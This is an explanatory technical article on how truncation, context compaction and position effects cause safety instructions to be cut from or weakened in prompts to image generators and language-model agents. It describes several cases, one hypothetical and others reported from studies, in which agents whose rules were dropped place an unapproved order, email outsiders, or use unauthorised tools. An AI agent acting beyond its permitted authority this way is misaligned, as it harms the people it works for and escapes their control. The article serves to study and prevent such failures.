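# How token limits and position effects weaken safety instructions in prompts

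## What a safety instruction is and how a model can miss it

A safety instruction is text in a prompt, policy or conversation that tells an AI model what it must not produce or do, or what it must do first. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) to find a supplier for forty desk chairs and adds, "Do not place an order until I have approved it." The agent spends two hours collecting quotations, reading delivery terms and drafting comparisons. The record of this work nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, so the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary. The summary includes the three best quotations and the delivery date but omits the instruction to wait for approval. The agent then orders the chairs from the cheapest supplier.

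The rule failed because it was no longer in the text the model was working from. Nobody attacked this agent, and neither the model nor the task changed. The rule could also have failed in other ways, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model handles text.

### How a model takes in a prompt

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Apple's developer documentation page *LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.exceededContextWindowSize(_:)* gives roughly three to four characters per token in languages like English and one character per token in Japanese or Chinese. The manager's sentence has 47 characters, so it is about 12 to 16 tokens long.

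The context window is the largest number of tokens a language model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use Claude, compares it to a working memory. Recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, while the limit on Apple's page is 4,096. Much of that space goes to text the user never typed, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the description of every tool, whatever the tools return, and the answer itself. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of how agents lose their rules, therefore calculates the usable budget by subtracting the fixed text and the space reserved for the answer from the window. If a 4,096-token window holds 900 tokens of fixed text and must leave 1,000 for the answer, 2,196 remain for the task's rules, history and documents together.

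Image generators use a text encoder to turn the prompt into vectors, which steer the image. Given "a crowded market at dusk, no weapons", the part of the generator that draws the picture receives only these vectors, so "no weapons" can't affect the image if no encoder receives it. CLIP, a widely used text encoder, accepts at most 77 tokens. Some generators have a second encoder with a higher limit. According to a reply to dunzic in *Input tokens limited*, the generator Flux pairs CLIP with T5, which can handle up to 512 tokens if the developer asks for that length. A phrase beyond CLIP's limit may therefore still affect the image through T5.

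Inside the model, tokens influence one another through attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, a network design built on this operation. For each token the model computes a query vector q, and for every token it can draw on, a key vector k and a value vector v. It then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. Dividing the sum by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, gives a score.
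2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using weight_i = exp(score_i) / Σ_j exp(score_j).
3. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the result to update the token's own vector.

In the phrase "do not order", if the token "order" puts a weight of 0.6 on "not", 0.3 on itself and 0.1 on "do", its updated vector carries a good deal of the negation. If the weight on "not" were only 0.01, the vector would carry almost none.

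Because attention weights always add up to 1, adding text reduces the weight on the existing text unless the scores change to compensate. If all scores were equal, a 15-token rule would get 1% of the weight in a 1,500-token input and 0.01% in a 150,000-token input. Real scores are far from equal, and training can teach a model to score a rule highly wherever it appears, so a longer input could weaken a rule but doesn't necessarily do so.

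The order of the terms also doesn't change a weighted sum, so attention alone could not distinguish "Ask before you order" from "order before you ask", which contain the same tokens. Positional encoding supplies the missing information. Vaswani and colleagues add a position-dependent pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. The pattern's first two numbers are 0.84 and 0.54 at position 1, and 0.91 and −0.42 at position 2. The model computes its attention weights from the resulting vectors, which is one reason a sentence's position can affect its influence.

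### Three routes to failure

A model may never receive a safety instruction, because software often cuts off the extra tokens when a prompt exceeds a length limit. This is called truncation, and it can remove, for example, a prohibition at the end of a long image prompt.

An instruction can also reach the model intact but have too little influence. One possible cause is a position effect, which is when a piece of text's location in the prompt, rather than its wording, changes how much it influences the output. Prompt length can matter too. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, so a model's effective length, the number of tokens it actually uses, can be far below its stated limit.

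The office manager's rule failed in a third way, by removal. The agent obeyed it for two hours, and then the harness dropped it from the model's input. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its history. Harnesses keep long jobs going by compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a shorter summary or excerpt. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction usually starts when the history reaches a fixed fraction of the context limit. If the fraction is 0.8 and the limit is 200,000 tokens, it starts at 160,000. The full history may well survive on disk, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) stresses that the agent does not act on that copy. A summary written to keep the work moving will naturally preserve more about the state of the task than about the conditions attached to it. In the real coding sessions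 that *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined, compaction dropped rules about how to work and what not to do about six times more often than specifications of what to build.

A safety instruction can be lost only in part. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a maintenance agent that may delete release files only if a certain verification succeeds. A summary might turn this into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which still looks like a rule but permits deletion without the verification. Santos-Grueiro calls this semantic weakening and distinguishes it from misbinding, where the wording survives but applies to the wrong object. Misbinding had the weakest support in the experiments.

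### Telling the routes apart

All three routes can end in the same forbidden act, so the act alone is little evidence of its cause. An investigator can start with the exact input the model received just before it acted, which may differ a good deal from the conversation on the user's screen. If the rule is missing from that input, the next step is to check earlier ones. If the rule appears in none of them, it never reached the model. If it appears until a compaction and not afterwards, it was removed.

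If a model misses a rule that is in its input word for word, the rule may have had too little influence. An experimenter can test whether position matters by moving the rule and changing nothing else. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested identical instructions in four placements. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated it. Repetition also adds a copy of the instruction, so position alone doesn't explain the full range. The instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its placement did. In short inputs, position may not matter at all. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of up to ten and whether models followed it.

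Long conversations differ from short ones in more than length, so experiments need a separate control for length. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran one scripted debugging session in three versions. The first had only the basic tools. The second added descriptions of twenty cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, and the third replaced these with neutral descriptions of similar length. Comparing the first two versions shows whether the added descriptions do harm, and comparing the second and third indicates whether the harm comes from their length or their meaning.

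Restoring a deleted rule can test whether its deletion caused a model to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports such a test on the model GLM-5.1, using rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. The uncompressed run shows that length alone did not cause the violations. Without that comparison, restoring the rule would be poor evidence that deletion was the cause, because Gamage found that repeating a faded rule also restored compliance when the original was still in the input.

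A missing rule does not always lead to a violation. Santos-Grueiro ran 90 trials under conditions that included lost or damaged rules, and the models proposed no unsafe actions. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents overstepped their authority in 87% of runs when a summary omitted the limits, and in none when the summary kept them. The difference probably comes from the requests and the available tools. Santos-Grueiro's final requests were neutral, such as "resolve the ticket", whereas Chen asked for exactly what the rule prohibited, and Ying and colleagues gave the agent access to a usable but unauthorised tool. When they offered no such tool, they recorded no violations. Without the rule, a model's behaviour depends on its own inclinations and on what it is able to do.

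### Degrees of silence

In a silent failure, the system keeps running and shows the user no error. Failures can be silent to different degrees, and CLIP's token limit can cause any of them, depending on the software around it.

In the forum thread *What happens if I exceed the number of tokens that fit in*, a user describes giving an over-long prompt to an image generator on a web page and getting an image back with no message. The user thought the end of the prompt had shown up in the picture but had no way to check. When the user ran the same prompt in software on their own computer, it produced a warning about the 77-token limit. In *The following part of your input was truncated because CLIP can only*, gebaltso asks about a similar warning that CLIP has lost part of the input. A developer who reads the log will find this warning, but someone who only looks at the finished image will not.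 In *Token indices sequence length is longer than the specified maximum sequence length*, a programmer passed 84 tokens to CLIP without cutting them first, and the calculation stopped with an error. This is the least convenient of the three outcomes but the safest, because no output appears without the missing text.

Makers of language models must choose whether to reject an over-long request or cut it. OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, a page of its developer reference, lists a truncation setting with two values. The default returns an error, and the alternative drops items from the beginning of the conversation, where users often put their rules. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, an older guide, notes that Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onward return an error "rather than silently truncating the context".

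Length errors of this kind catch only truncation. Fading and compaction don't trigger them, because a rule can fade in an input of permitted length, and compaction keeps the input within the limit. Gamage describes another way a failure can go unnoticed. Some safety instructions prohibit an action, and others require one. In Gamage's sessions, a model could keep including a required incident number in every answer while breaking a prohibition in the same answers. An operator who monitored only the incident number would have missed the violations.

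### Written rules and trained refusals

Models also refuse some requests that no prompt forbids, because developers train them to. This tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The attention weights described above are different numbers, which the model computes anew for each input. Truncation and compaction change the input but not the trained weights, so a trained refusal does not depend on any sentence in the prompt.

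Chen compared five organisation-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, with four general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisational rules and by 6 for the norms. But trained refusals have weaknesses too. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as inputs grew longer, sometimes upward, and suggests that something other than safety training may have triggered some of the refusals.

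The company that trains the model mostly cannot train the organisational rules into it as well, because it cannot know them. One model serves many customers, and an email to an outside lawyer that breaks the rules at one firm is routine at another, so a model trained to refuse all such emails would be useless to most of them. The rules also change. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a system for checking contracts against a company's policies, compares it only with methods that need no labelled examples for each policy, on the grounds that company rulebooks change frequently. A user's instruction may be even more short-lived. The office manager's instruction about approval was written for a single purchase and existed only in the conversation.

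This difference makes written rules harder to test. If a model declines to reveal a password, the cause may be the prompt or the training. Chen therefore ran the same tasks with no rule and found that the models did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs, so they would have appeared obedient in the other 53%. Gamage avoided the problem by choosing rules that safety training does not teach, such as never using bullet points. Compliance with such a rule almost certainly comes from the prompt, but Gamage acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether real security rules lose their effect at the same rate.

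## Length limits documented in image generators and language-model software

Truncation is the easiest of the three routes to study because a programmer has to specify exactly which tokens to remove, so anyone who reads the code can predict which part of a prompt will be cut. Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of image generators with public code, is a good first case because CLIP is its only text encoder, so every prompt must pass through it.

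### From prompt to picture in Stable Diffusion

Suppose a children's book publisher wants an illustration of a medieval market. The first 79 tokens of the prompt describe the stalls, costumes, weather and painting style, and the prompt ends "with no weapons, no blood and no injured people." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, this final phrase takes up tokens 80 to 90.

Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers* is a tutorial for Diffusers, a widely used library for running image generators. Its code for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would process the prompt as follows:

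1. The tokenizer splits the prompt into 90 tokens and replaces each with its number in CLIP's vocabulary.
2. It adds a start marker and an end marker, which makes 92.
3. It cuts the result to 77 positions. The markers occupy two of them, so 75 remain for the publisher's text. Tokens 76 to 90 disappear, which means the last four tokens of the description and the entire safety clause.
4. CLIP converts the 77 positions into 77 vectors.
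5. The image model starts from random noise and removes part of it in each of 25 steps, using the 77 vectors every time. A decoder turns the result into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

All 25 steps use the same vectors, so no later step can bring the clause back.

The end marker also makes a truncated prompt look complete. The truncation code in Towhee, a library that can run CLIP, keeps the first 77 entries and then overwrites the last one with the end marker, so the encoder receives input in the same form as a complete prompt of 75 tokens. The code cuts by token count, regardless of grammar. If the safety clause had begun at token 74, CLIP would have received "with no" and then the end marker.

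*TULIP*, a proposal for lengthening CLIP's input, explains that the limit comes from how CLIP encodes position. CLIP has fixed encodings for only 77 positions, whereas the original Transformer's sine and cosine patterns exist for any position. This is why the programmer in *Token indices sequence length is longer than the specified maximum sequence length* got an error about a mismatch between 84 and 77. Stable Diffusion 1.5 inherits the limit from CLIP (Zhu 2024, *Using Stable Diffusion with Python*). *TULIP* replaces the fixed encodings with relative ones, which represent the distance between tokens, and then trains the encoder further. This produces a different encoder, so the owner of an existing Stable Diffusion installation can't get the same effect by changing a setting. CLIP's effective length is even shorter than 77 tokens.

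### What the user and the developer see

The publisher sees a picture of a market, but not that the instruction was cut off from the prompt. If some of the figures carry swords, the publisher is likely to assume that the generator ignored the instruction and to add a more emphatic one at the end, where it will be cut off too.

A developer may see more in the log. In the forum thread *Run the demo will cause a waring*, someone ran a long prompt about a medieval witch through Diffusers and got two log lines. The first showed a length of 114 tokens against a limit of 77, with a warning about indexing errors. The second contained the part of the input that CLIP had lost. The 114 tokens include the two markers, so the prompt had 112 tokens of text and lost 37 of them. For the market prompt, the first line would show 92 against 77, and the second would contain the 15 missing tokens, including the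 safety clause.

The first line is misleading, because indexing errors occur only if the full prompt reaches the encoder. The second line is what an investigator needs, because it shows the missing text. A service could search that text for words like "no" and "without", and stop the job when it finds them.

Not all software logs the text it removes. The code in Hugging Face's tutorial, for example, has no step that prints it. Towhee raises an error when text is too long, unless the caller asks for truncation. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, truncates by default, according to its documentation on Mintlify.

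A service can also change its rule. Sogni's *Prompt Length Token Limits*, an older help page from an image-generation service, said that the service truncated overlong prompts and showed a red border around the text field when it did. The current page, Sogni's *Prompt Length & Token Limits*, says that the service never cuts a prompt. It now rejects an overlong prompt before the job starts, charges nothing, and tells the user the prompt's length and the model's limit. On Sogni's slower network, which has the 77-token limit, the market prompt would once have produced a picture without the safety clause, but it now produces no picture until the publisher shortens it.

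Sogni adds the user's chosen style to the end of the prompt, and both count towards one limit. If a service adds its own safety text in the same way and its software truncates long prompts, a user who writes 75 tokens leaves no room for the safety text. A user can do this unintentionally, without even knowing that the safety text exists. Putting the safety text first would protect it, but the software would then cut off the user's last words instead.

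### Guidance and the negative prompt

The prompt steers the picture through a calculation called classifier-free guidance. At each step the image model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the vectors of the prompt and once with the vectors of an empty prompt. Hugging Face's code combines the two predictions like this:

ε = ε_empty + s × (ε_prompt − ε_empty)

Here ε is the noise prediction that the software uses, and s is the guidance scale, which the tutorial sets to 7.5. The difference in brackets is the effect of the prompt, which s multiplies. If the model predicts 0.20 for some value with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the real one, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

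A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt, as the course notes *Stable Diffusion Pipelines and Deep Dive* explain. Putting ε_negative into the formula and rearranging gives:

ε = s × ε_prompt − (s − 1) × ε_negative

With s at 7.5, the software multiplies the prompt's prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the negative prompt's prediction. The subtraction pushes the picture away from whatever the negative prompt describes, so the publisher would write "weapons, blood, injured people" in the negative prompt, without the word "no".

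The negative prompt passes through the same tokenizer and encoder, so it has its own limit of 75 tokens for text, and Sogni checks the two prompts separately. Moving the publisher's prohibition to the negative prompt would keep it within the limit, since it needs only about six tokens there.

The limit is a bigger problem for a service that puts a long list of banned concepts in every negative prompt. If each concept takes two tokens and a comma, only the first 25 fit. An alphabetical list would probably be cut off somewhere between "blood" and "weapons". The formula subtracts nothing for the missing concepts, so the generator treats them as if they weren't banned.

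A complete negative prompt can also fail. When s is 1, the factor (s − 1) is zero and the negative prompt drops out of the formula. Some generators do not use negative prompts at all. Flux does not support them, according to a note in the code of dgenerate, a command-line tool for making images. A service that moved from Stable Diffusion to Flux and kept its list of banned concepts in the negative prompt could lose the entire list, however short it was.

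### Splitting long prompts into chunks

Developers have worked around the 77-token limit. A reply to kun1017 (2025), who had asked how to enter a longer prompt, quotes the method used by AUTOMATIC1111, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. In its example, the software splits a 120-token prompt into chunks of 75 and 45 tokens, pads the second to 75, and adds a start and an end marker to each. CLIP encodes the chunks separately, and the software joins the results into one sequence of 154 vectors for the image model.

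The market prompt would become two chunks of 75 and 15 tokens, with the safety clause at tokens 5 to 15 of the second chunk. The whole prompt would then reach the image model. But CLIP's attention works only within a chunk, so it would encode the clause without the scene that the clause refers to.

The boundary between chunks can also separate a negation from the word it negates. If "no" were token 75 and "weapons" token 76, the second chunk would begin with "weapons" and its vectors would not reflect the negation, so the instruction might act as a request for weapons.

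*compel 2.3.0* (Stewart, 2025), the release notes of a library for processing prompts, lists settings that can reduce this risk. Version 2.1.0 let users control how the library splits long text, with splitting by word as the default, and version 2.1.1 changed the default to splitting by sentence. Splitting by sentence should keep "no weapons" together if the prompt is written in sentences that fit in a chunk. But many image prompts, including the one about the witch, are long lists of phrases separated by commas.

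Chunking also affects the negative prompt. The image model processes both prompts in one batch, so a prompt of 154 positions needs a negative prompt of the same length. When Stewart's library first accepted long prompts, users had to create and pad the negative prompt themselves, even if it was empty, or the program stopped with an error.

At that stage the library still truncated long prompts by default. In version 2.2.0, Stewart added simplified classes for Stable Diffusion and SDXL that keep the whole text by default. A developer who switches to them therefore changes which words reach the image model, perhaps without meaning to.

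Some image generators accept longer prompts but still limit their length. Replicate's *stable diffusion long prompts* describes a modified version of Stable Diffusion that accepts up to 231 tokens, which is three windows of 77. Sogni's faster network once accepted 750 tokens, or ten chunks of 75. It now accepts 6,000 characters, or about 1,500 tokens by Sogni's estimate of four characters per token in English.

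### Why weighting cannot restore lost text

When a phrase seems to have no effect on the image, users often try to emphasise it. Hugging Face's *Prompting* describes a notation in which round brackets multiply a word's strength by 1.1, double brackets by 1.21, and "(cat:1.5)" by 1.5. The publisher could write "(no weapons:1.5)", and the software would scale the vectors of those words before passing them to the image model.

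Weighting can't recover a truncated clause, because truncation happens before CLIP produces any vectors and weighting happens afterwards. The market prompt's safety clause has no vectors to multiply. Software that doesn't support the weighting notation treats the brackets and numbers as ordinary text, so they use up some of the 75 places.

According to Stewart's release notes, early versions of the library crashed if a prompt had weighted text beyond the cutoff. Version 1.1.2 sensibly fixed the crash, but the fix also removed an accidental warning that the emphasised words were missing. Emphasising late text is useful only in software that also accepts long prompts, such as sd_embed, the library that Hugging Face recommends for the purpose.

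### Which image generators still have the limit

SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model, has two text encoders, and Stewart's code for it loads both. The encoders belong to the CLIP family and have the same token limit. They normally receive the same prompt, so the second encoder doesn't allow a longer one.

Stable Diffusion 3 adds a T5 encoder to its two CLIP encoders. After seeing the truncation warning, gebaltso found a way to send T5 a separate, longer prompt of up to 512 tokens. The market prompt's safety clause could reach the image model through T5, although CLIP would still cut it off.

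The truncation warning appears whether or not a model also has T5. In *Need help related to T5EncoderModel*, a developer took it as proof that T5 was not working, but a reply explained that the warning concerns only CLIP and that T5 uses the full prompt. When the warning appears, the text past the limit is therefore lost entirely in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only partly in models that also have T5. Some installations of Stable Diffusion 3 leave out T5 to save memory, and they also lose that text entirely.

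Most of the main image generators of 2026 no longer have the 77-token limit. FLUX.2, Qwen Image and Z-Image use language models instead of CLIP as text encoders. The table shows each generator's design and the limits that Sogni listed in September 2026.

| Image generator | Text encoders | Does the 77-token limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.x | One CLIP-type encoder | Yes, unless the software splits the prompt into chunks |
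| SDXL | Two CLIP-type encoders | Yes, unless the software splits the prompt into chunks |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP-type encoders and T5 | Only to the CLIP encoders, if T5 is installed |
| First-generation Flux | CLIP and T5 | Only to CLIP |
| FLUX.2, Qwen Image, Z-Image | A language model | No; Sogni accepts 6,000 characters |
| GPT Image 2 and 2.5 | Not public | No; Sogni accepts 32,000 characters |

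The older Stable Diffusion models and the many community models built from them use CLIP, and Stable Diffusion 3 and the first Flux models use it as one of several encoders. Sogni still offers all of these models, so CLIP's length limit remains relevant.

Sogni's figures are the number of tokens the service accepts, but a generator may not use all of them well. Sogni accepts 4,096 tokens for first-generation Flux, eight times the 512-token maximum for T5 given in the Flux discussion mentioned earlier. A prohibition at token 3,000 may therefore have no effect, even though the service accepts it.

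### What language-model software does with over-long input

Context windows are far larger than 77 tokens, but conversations and documents can fill them. When the input no longer fits, software may return an error or drop the oldest messages, the middle of the conversation, or the least relevant documents.

Programs that run models on a developer's own machine can return an error when a prompt is too long, as the Anthropic and OpenAI APIs do by default. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* shows Docker Model Runner, which normally uses the llama.cpp engine, rejecting an 8,860-token prompt because the context window was set to 8,192 tokens. The error message includes both numbers, so the developer knows how much to remove.

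When a prompt is too long, an error prevents a safety instruction from being cut off unnoticed, but only until other software responds to the error. Modular's *PromptTooLongError* describes an error type that covers both language models and the text encoders of image generators. It gives "truncate and retry" as an example of what a program might do next, which would turn a visible failure into a silent one. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code first retries with less space reserved for the answer, then compacts the history if that can't work.

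Users may also not see the explanation. In *Obsidian Copilot*, someone using a note-taking assistant with LM Studio, a program for running models locally, saw only "(no status code or body)". LM Studio's console showed the cause, a prompt too long for the context window.

Sometimes the input fits in the context window but leaves too little room for the answer. Claude models from version 4.5 onward accept such a request and stop generating text when the window is full. As a result, an instruction can go unfulfilled even though the model processed it correctly. For example, if the system prompt tells a pharmacy's assistant to end each answer with a dosage warning, the answer may stop before the warning.

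#### Dropping the oldest messages

OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option called "auto" that drops the oldest items. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on the local-model program Ollama, describes similar behaviour as Ollama's default. When a prompt exceeds the configured window, Ollama removes the oldest messages until the rest fits, without showing the user an error. It records the removal only in its most detailed log, which developers normally leave off.

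The office manager's instruction to wait for approval would be among the first sentences dropped. An operator's system prompt is often safer from removal. Ollama keeps system messages where it can. Aspose's commercial library keeps the system prompt and the most recent turns by default, according to its manual, *cache cleanup strategy*. An operator who tests only the system prompt could therefore conclude that rules survive long conversations, even though users' own rules do not.

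OpenAI's interface for live conversations also drops messages from the beginning unless the developer turns truncation off, according to *Class RealtimeTruncation*. Developers can have it remove more than necessary each time so that it truncates less often. A user in *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?* concluded that the system message is kept, because OpenAI describes another setting as the share of "post-instruction" tokens to retain. This is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI should state explicitly whether the safety rules stay in place.

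LM Studio has a setting for what to do when the context window overflows. One plugin's developer chose to stop at the limit because LM Studio's own truncation could drop the only user message, which made some models crash, according to the plugin's release notes on LM Studio's website.

#### Dropping the middle or the least relevant text

OpenAI once described "auto" differently, as dropping items from the middle of the conversation. *Documentation issues*, a complaint on its developer forum, quotes that wording, and OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation* also uses it. The difference matters for a rule in the first message, which a cut at the beginning would remove first and a cut in the middle would leave in place.

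Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an "AUTO" setting that drops text by relevance instead of age. The setting splits the supplied documents into pieces, ranks them and drops the lowest-ranked until the input fits. It never drops the last few messages, and it returns an error if these and a single document are too long to fit together.

Cutting text by relevance can remove safety instructions. Suppose a bank gives its assistant product leaflets and a policy that forbids advice on individual investments. If a customer asks which fund had the lowest fees last year, the leaflets match the question much more closely than the policy does, so the policy may be cut first. The bank could avoid this by putting the policy in the system prompt, although Cohere's page does not specify whether the system prompt is exempt.

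| Software | When the input is too long | Is the system prompt kept? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard interface | Error by default; "auto" drops the oldest items | Not specified for "auto" |
| OpenAI, live conversations | Drops the oldest messages unless turned off | Probably |
| Anthropic, developer interface | Error | Yes, because nothing is dropped |
| Cohere, set to "AUTO" | Drops the least relevant documents | Not specified |
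| Ollama, according to FAUN.dev | Drops the oldest messages | Where possible |
| Docker Model Runner | Error | Yes, because nothing is dropped |
| Aspose | Drops the oldest messages | Yes |

A company's chat app can differ from its developer interface, so its manual for developers is a poor guide to what happens to a rule that a user types into the app. Anthropic notes that apps such as claude.ai may drop the oldest messages first. According to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*, when a message is too long, the app asks the user to shorten it or start a new conversation. For subscribers who have enabled code execution, the app instead summarises earlier messages automatically.

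A system prompt can also disappear from a short conversation. OpenAI lets developers send one in a field called "instructions" and continue a conversation by giving the identifier of the previous response. According to OpenAI's developer reference, the earlier messages carry over but the instructions do not. If a developer sends safety rules in this field only once, the model produces every answer after the first without them. OpenAI presents this as a convenience because it makes system prompts easy to swap.

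### How far documentation can be trusted

Documentation can be wrong about the software it describes. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that OpenAI's "auto" truncation setting was shortening inputs well within the context window. Another user tested this on GPT-5.2 with a single long text. OpenAI's counting tool reported 136,958 tokens with truncation disabled and 72,002 with "auto", although another participant put the model's input limit at 272,000.

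The second user then split a text of almost the same length into two messages of about 68,000 tokens each, and nothing disappeared. The setting seemed to have an undocumented limit of roughly 72,000 tokens per message. If so, an operator who pasted a 100,000-token rulebook into one message would have lost more than a quarter of it without seeing an error. It is unclear from the counts which part went missing.

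Code is better evidence than a manual because it is what runs. When the market prompt is run through the code from Hugging Face's tutorial, CLIP never receives the safety clause. That is certain only for one version with one set of options, and both Sogni and Stewart have changed their defaults.

How often truncation removes safety text in practice depends on how long people's prompts are and where the safety text appears in them, which can't be learned from code or manuals. Suppose a tenth of a service's prompts exceed 75 tokens and one in a hundred ends with a safety clause. The share of all prompts that lose such a clause could then range from zero to one in a hundred, depending on how many of the prompts with a clause are also over 75 tokens. The overlap is probably larger than chance would produce, because people who add a safety clause tend to write detailed prompts, and the clause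 itself adds length.

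## Mathematical explanations of why position matters

A safety instruction can fit within every length limit and still have too little influence on the output. Several 2026 papers try to explain this by the Transformer's design. The simplest case to calculate is a model that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens.

### Dilution

Adding text to a prompt reduces an instruction's share of the attention. If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, a 50-token instruction would receive 5% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.05% in a 100,000-token prompt.

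Trained models can avoid this dilution because attention weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, so a modest difference in scores makes a large difference in weight. If each token of the instruction scored 4.7 higher than the tokens around it, it would get about 110 times their weight, and the instruction would keep its 5% of the attention among 100,000 tokens.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves a limit on this escape. Suppose a prompt of P tokens precedes i other tokens, and the highest and lowest scores differ by Δ. The prompt's share of the attention is then at most

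P × e^Δ / (P + i)

For any fixed Δ, this share shrinks towards zero as the text grows, but training can make Δ very large. In Pythia-160m, a small language model with public training checkpoints, Xiang measured a typical Δ of about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 afterwards. At 17, e^Δ is about 24 million, so the formula would let a 50-token instruction keep all of the attention until the input passed a billion tokens, far more than any current context window holds. Dilution is therefore the default, but the formula allows training to overcome it.

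### The causal mask and a four-token example

Dilution alone affects all positions equally. Positions differ because language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not later ones. Models that generate text one token at a time need this restriction because later tokens don't exist yet. The vector at the last position determines the next token, so a token's influence depends on how much of its information reaches that vector.

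If the prompt "Ask before you order" has one token per word and attention is even, then in the first layer "Ask" can attend only to itself, "before" averages two vectors, "you" averages three and "order" averages four. Each word therefore has a weight of 0.25 in the last vector.

In the second layer, "order" averages the same four positions again, but the first layer has already mixed their vectors. "Ask" makes up all of the first vector, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521. "Order" appears only in the fourth vector, so its weight is 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.063.

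This leaves out the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to the vector that went in, so part of the old vector remains. A simple way to include it is to make each new vector half the old one and half the attention average.

| Token | One layer of attention | Two layers of attention | Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.25 | 0.521 | 0.255 |
| before | 0.25 | 0.271 | 0.193 |
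| you | 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| order | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.391 |

The weights in the last column are high at both ends and low in between, which researchers call a U-shape. The mask gives early tokens more weight because more of the later vectors contain them. The residual connection gives the last token more weight because it preserves that token's own vector. A rule in the middle of a long conversation, such as a spending limit that the office manager adds an hour into the job, has neither advantage.

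However, if the half-and-half mixing in this example continues for 24 layers, "Ask" ends up with 99.7% of the weight and the U-shape loses its rise at the end. The shape depends heavily on how much each layer mixes, and the theories of the U-shape differ in how they set that amount.

### Is the U-shape built into the architecture?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape exists before a model has learned anything. The theory describes a network with random weights, where queries and keys are unrelated, all scores are close to zero and attention is nearly even. It leaves out the parts of the network that process each token separately, and it assumes the same mixing in every layer. For attention without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x, where 0 is the start of the prompt and 1 is the end, is

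(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

where H is the number of layers. With two layers, this gives 4.6 for a token 1% of the way into the prompt, 0.69 for one halfway and 0.11 for one at 90%. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

Chowdhury tested the theory on a 24-layer network with the Qwen2 architecture, random weights and 2,048 tokens of input, measuring how strongly a tiny change to each token's vector altered the output. The result matched the formula closely, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and removing the positional encoding hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the weak influence of middle tokens can arise without positional encoding, which earlier explanations often gave as the cause.

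The U-shape remained after training. The ratio between the strongest and weakest positions was about 100 in the random network and about 1,000 in the trained one. Training also spread the spike at the end over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens. The wider spike matters for safety instructions because a spike on a single token would do little for a 15-token reminder at the end of a prompt. The trained model was also especially sensitive at the boundaries between documents, so a rule in the middle of a prompt might be at less of a disadvantage if it opens a clearly separate section. Chowdhury did not test this with rules.

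The paper overstates how weak the middle is. It describes a "dead zone" where influence shrinks with the factorial of the depth, which would leave almost none in a 24-layer model. That factorial applies to information that passes through attention in every layer. Residual connections also let information pass through attention once and skip the other layers, and this route contributes equally at every position. Chowdhury's full formula includes such routes, so the middle still has some influence, though it is weak.

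#### Measuring the mixing in trained models

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measure how much each layer mixes instead of assuming one value. Under a condition that their measured attention patterns very nearly meet, they prove that the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens and that stronger residual connections shift it towards recent ones. A positional encoding that favours nearby tokens also shifts influence towards recent ones.

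To predict a model's influence profile, they wrote each layer as a table of weights, like the one for the four-token example, and multiplied the tables together. They compared the predictions with measured influence in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on up to three collections of text each. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move along the prompt for the prediction to match the measurement. The error was 62% of the prompt's length with attention alone, 60% with half-and-half mixing, and 9% with measured mixing.

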